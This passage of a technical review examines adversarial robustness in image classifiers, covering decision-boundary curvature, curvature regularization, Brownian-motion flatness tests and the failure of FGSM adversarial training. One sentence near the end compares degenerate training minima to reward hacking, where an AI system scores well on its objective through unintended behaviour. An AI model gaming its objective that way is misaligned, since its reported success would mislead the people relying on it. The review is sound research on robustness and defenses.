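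A small gap alone is not sufficient evidence, because gradients that mislead both attacks would also produce one. Here, the smaller eigenvalues support the same conclusion.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, found a similar effect on ImageNet. DeepFool typically needed about half as many steps on an adversarially trained network as on an ordinary one, although the change it had to make was many times larger.

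A flatter boundary also helps attackers who see only the predicted label. Without gradients, they have to use the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, which is easier when it faces the same way over a wide area. Rahmati and colleagues found that adversarial training still forced these attackers to make larger changes to the input, but the improvement was smaller than against attackers with full access to the network.

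Flatness may not explain all of that difference. Label-only attacks find less efficient perturbations even on ordinary networks, which leaves less room for improvement. Comparing two of these attacks gives more specific evidence. They did about equally well on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained one, the attack designed for flat boundaries needed much smaller perturbations than the other.

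### A bound on the smallest successful attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem that relates curvature to the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It covers two classes and assumes that the loss near the image is quadratic:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian at the image. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold, which is log 2 for cross-entropy, and c is the amount by which the loss must rise to get there. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, taken to be positive, and u its eigenvector of length one. The length of the smallest successful perturbation r* then satisfies

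(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

A perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the slope and ½να² through the curvature. Setting the sum equal to c and solving for α gives the lower bound on the left-hand side. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u or −u, whichever goes uphill, which raises the loss by |gᵀu|α + ½να². The attack succeeds once this increase reaches c, so the smallest successful perturbation cannot be longer than the α at which that happens.

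Multiplying the loss by a constant scales g, ν and c by the same factor and leaves the distance unchanged, so we can set c = 1. The table compares the lower bound with c/‖g‖, the distance an attacker would have to move the input if the loss had no curvature.

| Gradient length | Curvature ν | Distance without curvature | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 |
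| 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.085 |

In the first three rows, the gradient is fixed and higher curvature brings the nearest error closer. In the fourth row, the gradient is ten times smaller. The slope alone would put the nearest error at distance 10, but curvature can bring it to within 0.4, barely farther than the 0.33 in the row above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that a network with tiny gradients can stop attacks that follow gradients while errors remain nearby.

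In the last row, by contrast, the gradient is so steep that removing all the curvature raises the lower bound only from 0.085 to 0.1. Reducing curvature can never raise this bound above c/‖g‖, so it helps little when the gradient alone is steep enough for a small perturbation to cause an error.

This distinction also helps reconcile the theorem, which links more linear behavior to robustness, with the 2014 argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. A linear model is vulnerable when its slope, added up over thousands of pixels, is large. Curvature increases that vulnerability by letting the slope grow as the input changes, so a network can benefit from being more linear as long as it does not also become steeper.

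The two bounds are close when the gradient points along the most curved direction. For a gradient of length 1 and ν = 4, a cosine of 0.43 between the two directions gives a range from 0.5 to 0.61, and a cosine of 0.90 gives 0.5 to 0.52. These bounds are on straight-line (L2) length. On CIFAR-10, converting them to a limit on each pixel can introduce a factor of up to about 55, so the theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than for predicting robust accuracy at 8/255.

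### Training for low curvature

Adversarial fine-tuning changed curvature and robustness together, so it did not establish whether one caused the other. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised curvature regularization (CURE), which adds a curvature penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images.

They began with the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is small only if every eigenvalue is close to zero. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, so it could in principle be estimated by sampling. But most random directions contribute little, because only a few eigenvalues are large. They used a single direction for each image instead, the sign of the loss gradient, since the gradient tends to point where curvature is high. One training step works as follows:

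1. Compute the loss gradient at the clean image, take the sign of each entry, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction z.
2. Move a distance h along z and compute the gradient again.
3. Calculate the penalty L = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², which is zero if the gradient has not changed.
4. Adjust the weights to lower ℓ(x) + γL, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They fine-tuned ordinary networks in this way for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five and then holding it there. They set γ to 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger network, a WideResNet.

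CURE shifts the image in the same direction as FGSM. But while FGSM training lowers the loss at the shifted image, CURE penalizes changes in the loss gradient between the original and shifted images. A related method, local linearity regularization, penalizes the error of a linear approximation to the loss.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at radius 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

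| Training | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, WideResNet | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

CURE achieved 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 and 90% on the WideResNet. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, its robust accuracy was 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for ordinary training.

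These gains were not due to gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective, leaving it at 44.5%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applied a stronger test to dozens of published defenses. The test, AutoAttack, is a standard combination of four attacks, one of them gradient-free. It lowered the accuracy of the CURE networks to 33.7% and 38.5%, and that of the WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues to 44.0%. Several other defenses lost more than 30 points.

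Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a cause of adversarially trained networks' robustness, not just a by-product of the training. The CURE results are strong evidence that penalizing changes in the gradient can produce real robustness without training on the loss at altered images. CURE still falls about 4 to 7 points short of adversarial fine-tuning, even though the curvature profiles after the two methods looked very similar. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may have effects that second derivatives don't capture, or that they chose poor values for h and γ.

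The causal argument has a more basic problem. The penalty is on the absolute change in the gradient, which a network can reduce by becoming less steep everywhere. A smaller slope makes the network harder to attack whether or not the boundary becomes flatter.

### Separating curvature from slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, separated the two effects by dividing the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient. This normalized curvature stays the same if the loss and its gradient shrink in proportion.

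They then built a network with low normalized curvature but no limit on its input gradient. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth function with adjustable sharpness, and trained the network with a penalty on sharpness. They also limited how much each layer could amplify its input, because strong amplification in one layer increases the effect of bends in the next. For comparison, they trained other networks with a penalty on the gradient, with both penalties, with CURE, and with three-step PGD.

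All the networks were versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The accuracies below were measured under PGD attacks with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm, or straight-line length.

| Training | Average gradient length | Normalized curvature | Accuracy at length 0.1 | Accuracy at length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
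| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Small gradients | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalized curvature to about a quarter without reducing the gradient added only two points of robust accuracy. The gradient penalty added more than 23 points, although it also lowered curvature. CURE more than halved the gradient, and its results almost matched the gradient penalty's. In this experiment, the smaller gradient can account for most of CURE's benefit.

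Curvature did matter once the gradients were small. Adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points for perturbations of length 0.1 and by 4.6 points for those of length 0.2. The quadratic approximation predicts this pattern, because the effect of the slope grows in proportion to distance and the effect of curvature grows with the square of distance. These perturbations were small by the usual standards (Croce and Hein, for instance, used a length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10), so curvature may matter more at the radii researchers normally test.

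The last row also fills a gap left by using DeepFool. PGD training reduced normalized curvature from 271 to 64 and more than halved the gradient's length, so it flattened the loss more than the smaller gradient alone would explain.

### Curvature at the image and around it

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained two vision transformers on ImageNet, one with a gradient penalty using only clean images and the other with three-step PGD. Under AutoAttack at radius 4/255, the gradient-penalty model reached 51.6% accuracy and the PGD model 56.1%, compared with 0% for an ordinary transformer.

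The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs reached 6.8%, but replacing the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative, raised this to 30.0%. The same replacement raised the result of adversarial training only from 31.6% to 32.6%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network changes in jumps, so gradient descent does not reliably reduce the penalty.

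The two robust transformers, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other with PGD, had almost the same average gradient length at the clean images, and their normalized curvatures there were 2.15 and 2.17. The ordinary transformer's normalized curvature was around 10,000 and varied greatly between images. Gradient length and curvature at the clean images don't explain why the PGD-trained transformer did 4.5 points better under attack than the one trained with a gradient penalty.

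But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image toward its attacked version, curvature rose much more sharply in the network with the gradient penalty. A straight-line approximation within the box also had more than twice the average error for that network. Training on clean images can smooth the loss at those images without smoothing it across the rest of the region an attacker can reach, whereas PGD training uses examples from that region.

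Walter and colleagues identify another way flatness at a single point can be misleading. They measure flatness in the weights of the last layer, but show that it also limits how quickly the loss can change near an input. This limit applies only locally, and they found that attacks often move an image out of a region where the loss is sharply curved and into a large, flat region where the network is confidently wrong. One factor in their measure is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the network assigns to each class. The sum is 0.5 when the network splits its probability evenly between two classes and close to zero when it is almost certain, even if it is wrong.

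### Changing the activation functions

Other researchers have altered curvature by changing the activation functions, the nonlinear units in each layer. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) found that activations with sharper bends produced larger eigenvalues in the input Hessian, and linked this to lower robustness.

In *Curvature Tuning* (2025), Hu and Balestriero replaced every ReLU in already trained networks with a smoother function and left the weights unchanged. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by a relative 11.8% for a ResNet-18 and 348% for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's accuracy therefore became about 4.5 times as high, so it cannot have started above about 22%. Changes in the weights can't explain these gains, but changes in slope could, because smoothing the activations affects slope as well as curvature. Hu and Balestriero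 also chose the amount of smoothing by its performance on the test set, which favors the method.

Reducing curvature too far may lower robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the sharpness of the activations in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. They attribute the drop below 4 to networks too inflexible to fit the task. The peak appeared with two architectures and three training methods, although they trained only one network for each setting. This is indirect evidence about boundary curvature, because the sharpness of an activation is not the curvature of the boundary, and the Hessian they computed was with respect to the weights.

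Curvature can also result from what a network learns. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) added an easily learned pattern to the training images and found that curvature rose only when the network had to combine the pattern with the images' original features. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that, in a small network, keeping the loss highly linear might be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but was not necessary.

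## Testing flatness with Brownian motion

A network's error rate on noisy copies of an image depends only on where the copies end up, not on what lies between them and the image. In 2021, Georgiev and colleagues added the noise in hundreds of small steps and checked the network's label after each one. This let them compare how often a random path touches the error set with how much of the surrounding space the error set fills. They ran the same tests on networks trained on clean images, noisy images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. Neither Ford and colleagues nor Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tested FGSM training.

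### From heat to random paths

The idea comes from the physics of heat. Suppose the decision boundary stays at temperature one while everything else starts at zero. An image near the boundary warms up at a rate that depends on how close the boundary is and how much of it faces the image. In *Robust or vulnerable*, a plain account published by the Lamarr Institute, two of the researchers compare the boundary to an old-fashioned radiator, whose angular shape gives it more surface to emit heat.

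Solving the heat equation in 3,072 dimensions is impractical, but a theorem called the Feynman–Kac formula turns the problem into estimating a probability. The temperature at the image after time t equals the probability that a particle starting at the image and following Brownian motion touches the boundary within that time. Brownian motion is a continuous random path whose movement in each coordinate over a time t is normal with variance t and independent of its earlier movement. A computer can approximate it by repeatedly adding a little Gaussian noise to the image.

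The method uses only the network's labels, so misleading gradients cannot distort it.

### The four quantities

Georgiev and colleagues start each Brownian path at an image with n values, the center of a ball of radius r. Brownian motion typically travels a distance of √(nt) in time t, so they let each path run for t = r²/n, which typically brings it close to the surface of the ball.

The relative error volume μ is the share of the ball's volume that lies in the error set. The hitting probability ψ is the chance that a path touches the error set at any point during its run. The isocapacitory saturation τ compares the two:

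τ = ψ^(n/(n−2)) / μ

The exponent comes from an inequality that limits how large an error set can be if random paths rarely touch it. For CIFAR-10, the exponent is 1.0007, so τ is almost exactly ψ/μ unless ψ is extremely small.

The fourth quantity, the isoperimetric saturation, turns the test that Ford and colleagues used into a ratio. It divides the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error by the largest value that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows:

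median distance / (−r Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n)

Here r/√n takes the place of the noise level σ. The ratio is 1 for a half-space and lower for other shapes.

### Why a flat boundary gives a value of two

If the boundary is a plane at distance d, only movement toward the plane matters, and this movement is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. Consider a path that touches the plane and ends beyond it. Reflecting the part after the first touch gives another path, just as likely, that ends in front of the plane. Exactly half of the paths that touch the plane therefore end beyond it, which gives

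ψ = 2Φ(−d/√t).

The error volume is the part of the ball that the plane cuts off. In high dimensions, the coordinate of a random point in the ball along any one direction is close to normal, with standard deviation r/√n = √t. The plane therefore cuts off a fraction of about Φ(−d/√t), and τ is about 2.

This value depends on the dimension. Georgiev and colleagues calculate a ratio of 3.32 for a straight boundary that cuts off a tenth of a disc in two dimensions. Even in high dimensions, τ rises steeply if the plane is so far from the image that it barely cuts the ball, because paths can leave the ball but μ counts only the volume inside it. With μ at 1% on CIFAR-10, the plane is only 0.042r from the image, which is too close for this to happen.

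### Spikes and bends

A thin spike gives a higher τ than a plane because a path that enters the spike soon leaves, so many more paths touch it than end inside it. Georgiev and colleagues prove that if the error set is a cylinder reaching into the ball, τ grows without limit as the cylinder gets thinner. Shrinking the cylinder's radius by a factor of λ reduces its volume by a factor of λⁿ⁻¹, but its capacity, which bounds the hitting probability from below, by a factor of only λⁿ⁻³.

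This result gives little indication of how large τ will be in practice. For one spike in 3,072 dimensions, ψ becomes so small that the exponent in τ cancels nearly all the gain. The proof then guarantees an increase in τ of only about 0.05% when the radius is halved. In the experiments, μ is fixed at 1%, and because ψ cannot exceed one, τ cannot exceed 100. An error set made of thin spikes would need very many of them to fill 1% of the ball.

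The surface area of the boundary does not determine ψ either. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a book opened to 180, 90 or 45 degrees. Its pages have the same area at each angle, but a random path is less likely to hit the book at smaller angles.

They also prove that, at a fixed distance from the image, a flat boundary gives the lowest possible τ, and that larger values imply more curvature. The proof assumes that the whole boundary lies beyond the plane that touches it at the point nearest the image. This excludes boundaries that bend around the image, for which τ can fall below 2.

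### The experiment

For CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture in Ford and colleagues' noise study. For MNIST, they used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They tested each network on 1,000 test images as follows:

1. Choose the radius r at which the error set fills 1% of the ball, using 10,000 random points in the ball to measure its share.
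2. Start 10,000 random paths of 400 steps at the image and count how many touch the error set.
3. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of the image and search for the nearest error to each with 400 steps of PGD.

The first two steps give τ, and the third gives the isoperimetric saturation.

Sampling limits the precision of τ for a single image. If the boundary is flat, about 200 paths touch it and about 100 of the random points are errors. Chance variation in these two counts gives τ an uncertainty of about 12%, so τ would vary somewhat around 2 even if every boundary were flat.

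Using 400 separate steps also introduces a bias, because a path can cross the boundary and return between two checks. This lowers the expected value for a plane from 2 to about 1.85. The bias can be much larger for fine structure. A typical step is 0.05r long, which is more than the 0.042r between the image and a flat boundary. Most of that movement is parallel to the plane, so a path seldom jumps across it and back, but a path can easily jump over a thin spike.

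### What defensive training changed

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the isoperimetric saturation of the two main networks, bringing it closer to the value for a flat boundary. Both also increased r, noise training more than adversarial training. Ford and colleagues had found the same ranking for the noise level needed to produce a 1% error rate.

The values of τ generally stayed well below 2 after every training method. FGSM and PGD adversarial training had no clear effect on τ, while noise training consistently lowered it. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that defensive training flattens the boundary overall but leaves regions near the images that are "wiggly and fuzzy" on a finer scale.

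They also conclude that defensive training does little to protect a network from random paths, but this is true only of paths whose length grows with r, the distance to the boundary. A defended network has a larger r, so a path must travel farther to have a similar chance of causing an error. The result describes the shape of the boundary after allowing for its distance, and does not mean that defended networks are as easy to fool as undefended ones with the same amount of noise.

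### A slight bend can explain the low values

Georgiev and colleagues describe a simple surface that gives values of τ similar to those of the defended CIFAR-10 networks. It is almost flat but bends around the image like part of a sphere with a radius of about 12.3r.

This slight bend matters because random paths move far sideways. Over a sideways distance r, a surface with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about ½κr², which is 0.041r here. A flat boundary with μ = 1% would be 0.042r from the clean image, so the bent one must be about 0.083r away, roughly twice as far, to have the same error volume.

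The table shows the values for continuous paths in 3,072 dimensions, calculated by treating each curved boundary as part of a large sphere. The error set fills 1% of the ball in every row.

| Boundary | Distance from the image | Paths that touch it | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.042r | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Bent around the image, curvature 1/(12.3r) | 0.083r | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Bent away from the image, curvature 1/(30r) | 0.025r | 3.4% | 3.4 |
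| Bent away from the image, curvature 1/(15r) | 0.009r | 16% | 16 |

The isoperimetric saturation hardly changes between these shapes. Nearly all noisy copies have moved about the same distance sideways, so the bend moves the boundary toward or away from them by nearly the same amount. The typical noisy copy is still about 0.042r from the boundary in every case. Georgiev and colleagues gradually bent a flat boundary in both directions, starting from a sphere of radius 15r, and found that the isoperimetric saturation stayed above 96% while τ changed greatly.

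The two measurements are therefore compatible. They suggest that the defended networks' boundaries are nearly flat at this scale but tend to bend slightly around the images. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network showed a similar pattern: its errors were farther from the clean images than they would be with a flat boundary.

Other shapes could produce a τ of about 1.4. The sphere curves equally in all directions, but a boundary that curves strongly in a few directions can have the same average departure from its tangent plane. If it curved in only ten directions, each curvature would have to be about 300 times the sphere's. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinary networks curve strongly in only a few directions, which makes this kind of shape plausible.

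### How strong is the evidence for spikes?

The Lamarr Institute goes further than the paper, concluding that even robust networks have "locally sharp and jagged surfaces". Most values of τ do not support this, because they were below 2, and spikes would push τ above 2.

The extreme values, which Georgiev and colleagues left out of their main plots, are better evidence for spikes. Values above 10 made up as much as 1.3% of cases after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after noise training. With μ at 1%, a value above 10 means that more than 10% of the paths touched the error set, compared with 2% for a plane. Sampling error cannot explain such a large difference for a single image.

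Georgiev and colleagues suggest that defensive training puts many geometric constraints on the boundary, which may become spiky where they conflict. But the three shares correspond to only about 13, 21 and 26 of the 1,000 images per network. Chance could easily account for the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. The difference between ordinary and noise training is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

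A high τ does not require a sharp spike either. In the last row of the table, a smooth boundary with a radius of curvature of 15r gives a τ of 16 because it bulges toward an image very close to it.

Images that the network mislabels even without noise could also raise the count. Every path from such an image starts in the error set, so ψ is 1, and τ reaches about 100 if the error set fills 1% of the ball. Georgiev and colleagues do not say whether they excluded these images. The ordinary WideResNet mislabeled about 5% of clean test images and the defended ones mislabeled 9% to 15%, so including them could make defended boundaries look spikier.

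The paper also compares a PGD example with the point where a random path first meets the boundary, and treats the difference as a sign of how far spikes reach toward the image. But a perfectly flat boundary would also produce a large difference, because a random path moves a long way sideways before it happens to move far enough toward the boundary, whereas PGD can go almost straight to it.

### Other networks

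Georgiev and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurements on ResNets with 32, 44 and 56 layers. Noise training and FGSM training again increased r and tended to raise the isoperimetric saturation, though less consistently than for the WideResNet. Both also lowered τ, moving it further from its value for a flat boundary. Saturation and τ therefore gave opposite results for which networks had flatter boundaries, as they would if defensive training bent the boundary around the images.

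Results on MNIST were less consistent. In a network with four convolutional and two linear layers, isoperimetric saturation was already high, and defensive training did not raise it as it usually does. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the weaker effects on MNIST to its nearly black-and-white images, which leave the boundary less freedom. They describe robust boundaries on MNIST as less spiky than those on CIFAR-10.

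They also tried to control τ directly by training a LeNet-5 on the points where random paths first met its decision boundary. This raised τ considerably but left the isoperimetric saturation about the same, so the two measures can change independently in trained networks as well as in model shapes. The network's accuracy on clean images was 97.2%, compared with 99.0% for the ordinary LeNet-5, and it performed worst of all the LeNet-5 networks under attacks and corruptions.

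### Other ways to measure complexity

*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) counts the linear pieces in the boundary. Noise training and adversarial training both reduced the average count on two toy datasets, a spiral and a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The reduction was small for the clusters and large for the spiral, where the perturbations were about as large as the gap between the classes.

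Kienitz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for CIFAR-10 from the labels of 132 blended images, not from a count of the boundary's pieces. Most of those images were too blurred to show a recognizable object. The count on toy data is more direct, but it may not carry over to photographs. Neither measure is the same as curvature, since a boundary can have many pieces that meet at very slight angles.

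Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measured the size of the boundary near the data. They sampled random points and used FGSM to check whether the label changed within a short distance. The share of points where it changed is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional equivalent of area. They varied dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and found that the more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

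Their experiments do not show how adversarial training affects the boundary, and they leave measuring curvature to future work. The method also depends on FGSM finding the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues found that in networks trained for many epochs, FGSM became much less effective far from the boundary because the gradients there were often close to zero. Masked gradients could similarly make a network's boundary appear smaller than it is.

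### How much noise the networks trained on

Georgiev and colleagues report training with Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.63. Ford and colleagues used standard deviations between 0 and 0.4, averaging 0.2, for their main CIFAR-10 comparison. If both descriptions are correct, Georgiev and colleagues trained their networks at a fixed noise level, with a standard deviation about three times Ford and colleagues' average.

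The variance may be a misprint for the standard deviation. Georgiev and colleagues also list a WideResNet trained at σ² = 0.1, while Ford and colleagues trained networks at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4. The pixel scale is uncertain too, because Georgiev and colleagues normalized the CIFAR-10 images by mean and standard deviation but do not state whether they added the noise before or after. If they added it afterward, a standard deviation of 0.63 would correspond to roughly 0.16 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

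Both studies found that noise training moves errors away from the images, but the lower values of τ could depend on stronger noise than Ford and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

### Was the FGSM network robust?

The experiment helps compare FGSM and PGD mainly because it includes both, but the paper gives too little information about the FGSM networks to interpret their results. Georgiev and colleagues added one FGSM example to the dataset for each training image, but their appendix omits the perturbation radius, the step size, and whether the attack started at the clean image or at a randomly shifted copy. They knew that this last choice could matter, because they cite Wong and colleagues' warning that FGSM training is robust only with precautions such as a random start.

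For CIFAR-10, the paper reports accuracy only on clean images. The WideResNet scored 94.6% after ordinary training, 87.1% after FGSM training and 85.1% after PGD training. These figures do not show whether the FGSM-trained network could withstand PGD attacks. The researchers did attack the MNIST LeNet-5 networks with PGD and found the adversarially trained ones more robust than the others, but this result may not carry over to the CIFAR-10 networks.

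Georgiev and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues as evidence that FGSM training already flattens the boundary, but that study did not test FGSM training. The 2021 measurements are therefore the first direct evidence in this line of work that FGSM training can raise isoperimetric saturation. They do not show that FGSM training produces the same boundary as PGD training. The 2.1% share of extreme values is for "adversarial" training, without separate figures for the two attacks.

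The scale of the measurements adds to the difficulty. If r corresponds to noise with σ = 0.1 on the usual pixel scale, a random path typically leaves the box of radius 8/255 after about three of its 400 steps, and nearly all the random points used to measure μ are outside the box. A network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD has errors inside the box, and these could have almost no effect on either μ or τ.

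## FGSM training without a random start

FGSM training that starts from the clean image often produces a network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this training in 2014, but other researchers did not show how badly it could fail, or explain why, until 2017.

### The first version

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave so linearly that many tiny pixel changes add up. Engineers build networks largely from linear pieces such as ReLUs because these are easier to train. A common explanation at the time was the opposite, that deep networks are extremely nonlinear.

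FGSM supported their argument. On MNIST at a radius of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, to 89.4%. They then trained a network to minimize the average of the clean loss and the loss under attack:

½ ℓ(x, y) + ½ ℓ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y)), y).

FGSM training lowered the error rate under FGSM to 17.9%. In control runs, training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. FGSM training also lowered the error rate on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% in a larger network.

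Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained network with FGSM examples computed on the original network. It misclassified 19.6% of these examples, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were computed from its own gradients. Attacks that use a network's own gradients should cause more errors, so this was an early hint that training had made those gradients less informative.

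### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used Inception v3, a large convolutional network, and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. They drew a new radius of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at a single radius became robust only at that radius.

After training on FGSM examples, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255, so the attack made images easier to classify.

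Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the changes it makes to the image carry information about that label. The researchers believe the network learned to recognize these changes because a single step makes them simple and predictable. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not.

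The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied, and with one-step attacks that do not use the true label. One of these one-step attacks, the least-likely-class attack, steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with it had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

Leaked labels may not fully explain why accuracy can be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this effect even when the attack did not use the true labels. It also reports that a correlation between loss gradients turned slightly negative for small perturbations, and suggests that following the clean image's gradient then lowered the loss instead of raising it.

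Avoiding label leaking did not make the networks robust to stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with the least-likely-class attack and tested it against an iterative version of that attack at 8/255. Its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Against repeated FGSM steps, the trained network's accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary one's, 23.5% compared with 26.4%. They were somewhat reassured to find that iterative examples computed on one network were less likely than one-step examples to fool another.

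### High accuracy under FGSM, none under PGD

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary, FGSM and PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of their larger network, a ResNet whose layers are ten times wider than the smaller network's.

| Test images | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
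| FGSM after a small random shift | 25.1% | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples (90.9% for the smaller network) than on clean images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, below that of the undefended network. Wong and colleagues later suggested that catastrophic overfitting, their name for this kind of collapse, may have caused such early failures.

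The training loss did not reveal the problem with FGSM training. For the smaller network, the average loss was 0.0115 on FGSM examples after FGSM training, compared with 1.11 on PGD examples after PGD training, so FGSM training appeared far more successful by the loss that each method minimizes.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, and the network can learn to handle those without becoming robust to others. They add that FGSM training can work at smaller radii, where the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

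### Training that weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. FGSM training replaces the highest loss in the box with the loss at the FGSM point:

min over θ of the average of ℓ(x + δ_FGSM(θ), y; θ).

The weights θ appear twice because they determine both the loss at the attacked image and, through the gradient, which image the attack produces. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore achieve a low value in either of two ways:

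- The loss is low throughout the box, so the network is robust.
- The loss at the FGSM point is low, but it is much higher elsewhere in the box.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. The network has become so hard to approximate with a straight line that FGSM no longer finds its errors, which is a form of gradient masking. The objective can be equally low for both solutions, so minimizing it does not favor the robust network. Mądry and colleagues' smaller network had a high PGD training loss, which suggests that a network may sometimes be unable to learn a robust solution but still able to learn a degenerate one.

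This can happen even if the weight updates are not optimized to weaken the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the FGSM perturbation will change when the weights change. Each update lowers the loss at the current FGSM points. If errors remain elsewhere in the box and the next FGSM examples also miss them, training has no examples that would correct them.

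Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

### An illustration of a folded boundary

An invented example shows how a network can classify both the clean image and its FGSM version correctly while making errors between them. Let s run along the straight line from the clean image, at s = 0, to the FGSM point, at s = 1. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that a negative margin means an error. Suppose that

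m(s) = 1 − 6s(1 − s).

| Position s | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m | 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The margin is 1 at both ends, so the network passes tests on clean images and under FGSM, but it mislabels every point between s = 0.21 and s = 0.79.

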